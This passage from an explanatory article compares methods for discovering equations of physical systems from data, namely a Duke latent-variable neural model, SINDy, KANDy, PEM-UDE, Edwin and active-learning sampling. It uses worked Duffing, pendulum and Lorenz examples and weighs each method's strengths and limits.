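Both descriptions can predict the ball's motion. With the formula, a computer needs only the present position and speed, and works forward in small steps. The Duke model needs one second of measurements first, but can then jump to any later time. The formula has an advantage outside the range of the recordings. If no recorded ball went beyond x = 2, the correct formula still gives an acceleration of 4 − 64 = −60 for a ball at rest at x = 4, while a neural network trained on those recordings has had no data from which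 to learn this.

The difference is larger when someone changes the system. Doubling the friction changes 0.5 to 1 in the formula. The resting points stay at −1 and 1, because friction doesn't act on a ball at rest. The eigenvalues for small oscillations in a valley change from −0.25 ± 1.39i to −0.5 ± 1.32i, so the oscillations die out twice as fast and each takes about 5 per cent longer. In the Duke model, the effect of friction is spread over the matrix and both networks, so the team would need new recordings and a new round of training.

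A formula can predict kinds of behaviour that never occurred in the recordings. If the term x becomes ax, the valley floors are at −√a and √a. As a falls from 1 to 0, they move together and merge, and below 0 the ball has a single resting point at x = 0. An outside force can be added to the formula as another term, whereas Moore and colleagues leave controlled systems to future work.

The formula's terms also suggest causes. The term −0.5x′ is friction proportional to speed, and x − x³ gives the slope of the landscape. Errors in the formula are also easier to find. For example, the preprint has a plus sign in front of the friction term, which would make the ball gain energy whenever it moved. A similar quick check would not reveal a wrong weight in the encoder.

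The Duke model is more convenient for other questions, such as which valley a fast ball will end up in. Setting x − x³ to zero gives all three equilibria, but doesn't show which starting positions and speeds lead to each valley. Mapping these basins from the formula on a grid of 100 positions and 100 speeds would take 10,000 simulations. The Duke model's static mode provides an approximate map as a single function.

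A scientist who has the correct formula for a system can also get learned coordinates by simulating the system and training a Duke model on the simulated recordings, as the team did for its seven simulated systems. Going from a trained encoder back to a formula is harder, because a short formula for the encoder's output may not exist. Moore and colleagues note that nobody has derived an analytical form of the Lyapunov function they learned for the Hodgkin–Huxley neuron.

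### Finding the formula with SINDy

The best-known way to find such equations is sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, which Steven Brunton and two colleagues introduced in 2016. Larrañaga, Fasel and Brunton (2026), in *How Low Can You Go?*, set out the standard procedure. Applied to the Duffing oscillator, with v for the speed, it works like this:

1. Record the position and speed at many moments, and measure or estimate the acceleration at each.
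2. List candidate terms, for example all products of powers of x and v up to degree three: 1, x, v, x², xv, v², x³, x²v, xv² and v³.
3. Use regression to find the ten coefficients whose weighted sum of terms best matches the accelerations. At x = 2 and v = 1, for instance, the terms have the values 1, 2, 1, 4, 2, 1, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the acceleration is −6.5.
4. Set every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero, and repeat the regression with the remaining terms until the list stops changing.

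With slightly noisy data, the regression might at first give 0.97x − 0.53v − 0.98x³ and seven other terms with coefficients below 0.03. A threshold of 0.1 removes those seven, and repeating the regression with the remaining three should bring their coefficients closer to the true values.

SINDy and extended dynamic mode decomposition both start from a list of functions that the user chooses. But SINDy needs equations only for the state variables, and those equations may be nonlinear, so the list doesn't have to be closed. Ten candidate functions can therefore be enough for a system that no finite list of powers describes linearly.

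Using a threshold assumes that the true equation has few terms and that none has a very small coefficient. If the friction coefficient were 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 would remove the friction term, and the resulting equation would describe a ball that rolls forever.

### When the list lacks the right terms

A pendulum's equation contains sin θ. If the list has only powers of θ, the best available formula is something like θ − θ³/6, the first two terms of the infinite series for sin θ. This formula is about 7.5 per cent too low at 90 degrees. At the upright position, where the true value is zero, it gives −2.03.

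*KANDy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) describes several systems with this problem. In ecology, the amount a predator eats levels off as its prey becomes plentiful. The usual expression for this is ax/(1 + bx), which a few powers of x can't reproduce accurately. Adding the expression to the list doesn't fully solve the problem, because regression adjusts only the weight in front of a term, and b is inside the term.

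Their method, KANDy, uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a type of neural network that learns the nonlinear functions themselves, as flexible curves of one variable. The user still supplies a list of terms, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. KANDy then learns a curve ψ for each term instead of a single weight:

dx/dt = ψ₁(θ₁) + ψ₂(θ₂) + …

If a curve is a straight line, its slope is equivalent to a SINDy coefficient. A curve can also bend, for example to level off as the predator's feeding does. After training, the software tries to match each curve with a simple function such as x or x², and sets to zero any curve it can't match well.

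For the Hénon map, a chaotic rule that advances two variables in steps, KANDy recovered every coefficient exactly. Its results for the three-variable Lorenz system were less accurate:

| Equation | Term | True coefficient | KANDy |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt | x | −10 | −8.86 |
| dx/dt | y | 10 | 9.65 |
| dy/dt | x | 28 | 27.4 |
| dy/dt | y | −1 | −0.70 |
| dy/dt | xz | −1 | −0.97 |
| dz/dt | z | −2.67 | −2.70 |
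| dz/dt | xy | 1 | 1.00 |

The learned equations contained the right terms, along with constants that don't belong there. They are useful for explaining the system, but the 30 per cent error in one damping coefficient would matter to anyone who wanted to predict the effect of changing that damping.

According to Clarkson University's *Clarkson Researchers Develop AI Tool That Finds the Equations Behind Complex Systems* (2026), KANDy can find equations where existing methods fail. Slote and colleagues compared it with other methods on Burgers' equation, in which waves steepen into shocks. The true equation has one term, the product of the wave's height and its slope. KANDy's error was 0.049, compared with 0.150 for ordinary regression and 1.562 for PDE-FIND, a relative of SINDy for quantities that vary in space.

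The comparison favours KANDy in some respects. The researchers gave it only four candidate terms, including the correct one. Its coefficient of −1.084 was almost the same as the −1.083 from ordinary regression (the true value is −1), so its advantage over regression came mainly from discarding false terms. PDE-FIND's method of calculating slopes breaks down at shocks, whereas KANDy's was designed for them, so the network isn't the main reason for the gap between their results.

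*Deep-Koopman-KANDy* (2026) applies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks to finding dictionaries for deep Koopman models, the family to which the Duke method belongs.

### When the measurements are noisy

SINDy needs rates of change, and calculating them from measurements amplifies noise. Suppose a researcher measures only the Duffing ball's position, every 0.05 seconds, with errors of 0.01. An acceleration calculated from three successive readings then has an error of about 9.8. That is about 25 times the largest acceleration that the slope of the landscape produces between the two valley floors, which is 0.39.

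Chesebro, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, avoid differentiating the data. In their method, PEM-UDE, the researcher writes down the part of the equation that is already known, f, and a small neural network, N, learns the rest. During training, an extra term pulls the simulated state x toward the measured state y:

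dx/dt = f(x) + N(x) + K(y − x)

The extra term matters because in a chaotic system a small simulation error grows at the rate λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent. When every variable is measured, the term changes this rate to about λ − K, so the error shrinks if K is larger than λ. But if K is much too large, the simulation follows the measurements closely even when the network is wrong, leaving little error for training to correct. For the Rössler system, another standard chaotic model, λ is about 0.1, and values of K between 0.18 and 0.25 worked well.

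After training, the researchers run SINDy's regression on the model's smooth output instead of the noisy data, then test the resulting formula without the correction. For the Rössler system, they assumed that two of the three equations were known and looked for the third, dy/dt = x + 0.2y. The regression found the right two terms, with coefficients of 1.01 and 0.17, and further tuning brought both to within three decimal places of the true values.

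A harder test used a chaotic electrical circuit that exists as hardware. The researchers added noise five times as large as the signal to one of its three variables, a voltage. PEM-UDE recovered the right terms but not the right coefficients. SINDy applied directly to the same data gave the wrong equation at all five settings tried, and at three of them the noisy voltage was missing from the equation.

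Getting the right terms from such poor data is impressive, although an assumed starting equation helped. Chesebro and colleagues note that they didn't test versions of SINDy designed to handle noise better. The Duke method needs no starting equation, but its team didn't test it under comparable noise.

### When nobody knows the variables

SINDy can't work if the recordings don't contain the right variables. One 128-by-128-pixel frame of a colour video of a pendulum contains 49,152 numbers. A list of all their products up to degree two would have about 1.2 billion terms, and even these wouldn't be enough, because a single frame doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving.

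The survey *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) states that the vast majority of discovery methods assume the state variables are already known, and cites earlier work by Chen as an exception. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to determine how many variables a system needs and to find a suitable set, using only video. Chen did this work at Columbia University, and it was published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2022.

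Their method first trains a network to predict the next two video frames from the previous two, using a bottleneck that reduces each pair to a much shorter list of numbers. The researchers then treat each list as a point and estimate the dimension of the set of points by counting neighbours within a given distance. Doubling that distance doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a curve, quadruples it if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in d dimensions. Another network then compresses each list to d variables.

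The team applied this method to nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, and reports accurate estimates of the number of variables where that number was known. Different sets of variables can describe the same system. Chen and colleagues suggest that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy could replace its angle and speed, though the energies alone wouldn't show which side the pendulum is on or which way it is moving.

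The smallest number of variables that describes the state is d, but a linear model may need a different number. For a pendulum, d is two, but the Duke model has three latent variables. The earlier method therefore can't simply replace the brute-force search for the size of the Duke models.

Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, required the variables to change smoothly from frame to frame and trained another network to give their rates of change. Solving for the point where these rates are zero locates an equilibrium, and the linear equations around it give the frequency of small oscillations. They tested the method on four systems, including videos of a real double pendulum. They regard these findings as an initial guide that scientists still have to verify.

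Huang and colleagues also warn that methods which impose linear dynamics often miss nonlinear behaviour. Moore and colleagues, from the same laboratory, impose linear dynamics but use a nonlinear encoder and decoder. Their method uses measured angles and speeds, and they name video and audio as future inputs.

Duke Pratt School of Engineering describes the work by Moore and colleagues as part of a long-term mission in Chen's laboratory to develop "machine scientists" that assist discovery. Newton's second law uses quantities that anyone can measure and applies to both planets and pendulums, whereas each Duke model uses its own variables, and nothing in it carries over from the pendulum to the circuit. The school's announcement is therefore too generous in comparing the new method with Newton's derivation of the equations that connect force and motion. Moore is more modest in the same announcement,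 saying the work is "not about replacing physics" but about reasoning from data where the physics is unknown or too cumbersome to write down.

### Compressing the data into variables with a meaning

Chung and colleagues try to find meaningful variables and a formula at the same time. Their method, Edwin, works on data that consist of shares adding up to one, such as the share of particle clusters that have each size k at time t. It approximates these shares as

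p(k, t) ∝ exp(−Z(t) Y(k))

and uses sparse regression to find a formula for Y and an equation for the rate of change of Z. Because Y is a formula in the measured size, a reader can work out what Z means.

In one test, Chung and colleagues simulated 70 particles that stick together, a process described by 70 coupled equations. Edwin reduced these to one equation, with Z′ proportional to −Z² and Y proportional to k, so 1/Z grows at a constant rate. Once the clusters are large, 1/Z is roughly their average size. The Duke weather model reduced 40 variables to 14, but none of the 14 has a comparable meaning.

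They also used fluorescence microscopy data on clusters of RNA and liposomes, small fatty particles that can carry RNA into cells. The data covered 12 cluster sizes at 28 time points, one minute apart. Edwin chose Y = log k, which makes the share of clusters of size k proportional to k^(−Z), and found the equation

Z′ = rZ(1 − Z/τ)

Z began at about 2.75 and approached τ, which is about 1.41. Single particles were therefore 6.7 times as common as pairs at the start and would eventually be 2.7 times as common. The researchers suggest that how quickly particles meet limits clustering at first, and how readily they stick limits it later.

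Diluting the liposomes by half lowered r but left τ about the same. A formula lets an experimenter match a change in the apparatus to a change in one number in this way. A full model of how clusters of every size combine would have needed 78 parameters, far too many for 28 time points.

Chung and colleagues compared Edwin with a Koopman autoencoder, a relative of the Duke model. With the same number of latent variables, both reconstructed the data accurately. The researchers then changed the conditions and used a short stretch of new data to update each model's equations of motion, leaving the Koopman network's encoder and decoder unchanged. Edwin's largest errors were typically at least ten times smaller than the Koopman network's. This fits the Duffing example, in which a change in friction would also require a new encoder. But the training data were scarce, with only one trajectory for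 three of the systems, and neural networks usually need more.

Edwin's main restriction is the kind of data it accepts. It can't use a pendulum's angle, for example, because the angle can be negative and isn't a share of anything, so the published version couldn't replace the Duke method on most of the Duke method's nine systems. Edwin's equations for Z can contain only powers and products. Chung and colleagues add that no method can recover the true equation above a certain level of noise.

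### Choosing the next experiment

The Duke team wants to use its framework to decide which data to collect. This would address a practical weakness, the amount of data needed, since the magnetic pendulum alone took 900 recordings. Moore, Mann and others published a related method in 2022 that uses active learning, in which a model's current gaps determine the next measurement, to map basins of attraction.

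Larrañaga and colleagues do this by fitting many SINDy models, each to a different random sample of the data collected so far, and comparing their predictions at a pool of possible starting states. They run a short trajectory from the state where the models disagree most, because a new measurement should be most informative there. They then refit the models and repeat the process until the models agree.

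On simulations of the Lorenz system with 5 per cent noise, this approach recovered the correct equations from 100 data points in ten short trajectories. The paper's discussion gives a lower figure of fewer than 50. Random sampling needed more data at every noise level tested.

Most of the chosen starting states lay well away from the attractor. The limit-cycle system with an exact solution in u, v and w shows why this helps. On the cycle, x₁² + x₂² equals 1, so the nonlinear term x₁(x₁² + x₂²) equals x₁, and the equation for x₁ reduces to dx₁/dt = −x₂. When Larrañaga and colleagues sampled near the cycle, SINDy found only linear equations. The Duke method would face the same problem, because w is always zero on the cycle and recordings made there contain no information about how fast the system approaches it.

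For equations that describe a whole field, the team reports needing 24 points for Burgers' equation and 100 for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic model of flame fronts. These counts understate the data used, because the researchers calculated slopes and rates of change from the complete simulated field before choosing points for the regression. In a laboratory, 24 isolated readings wouldn't provide those slopes.

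SINDy starts with a list that already contains the right terms and only has to find their coefficients, while the Duke encoder has to learn its functions from scratch. The Duke team's use of 600,000 recorded states for the Duffing oscillator therefore doesn't mean its method is thousands of times less efficient.

The same strategy could still reduce the number of recordings. The team could train several Duke networks and release the pendulum next from the state where their forecasts differ most. If the pendulum has several resting points, that state would probably be near a basin boundary, where the label has to change and data are most useful. The main obstacle is training time. Refitting a set of SINDy models is fast, but each Duke network needs 100 to 200 passes through the data, so the team would probably have to choose recordings in batches instead of one at a time.
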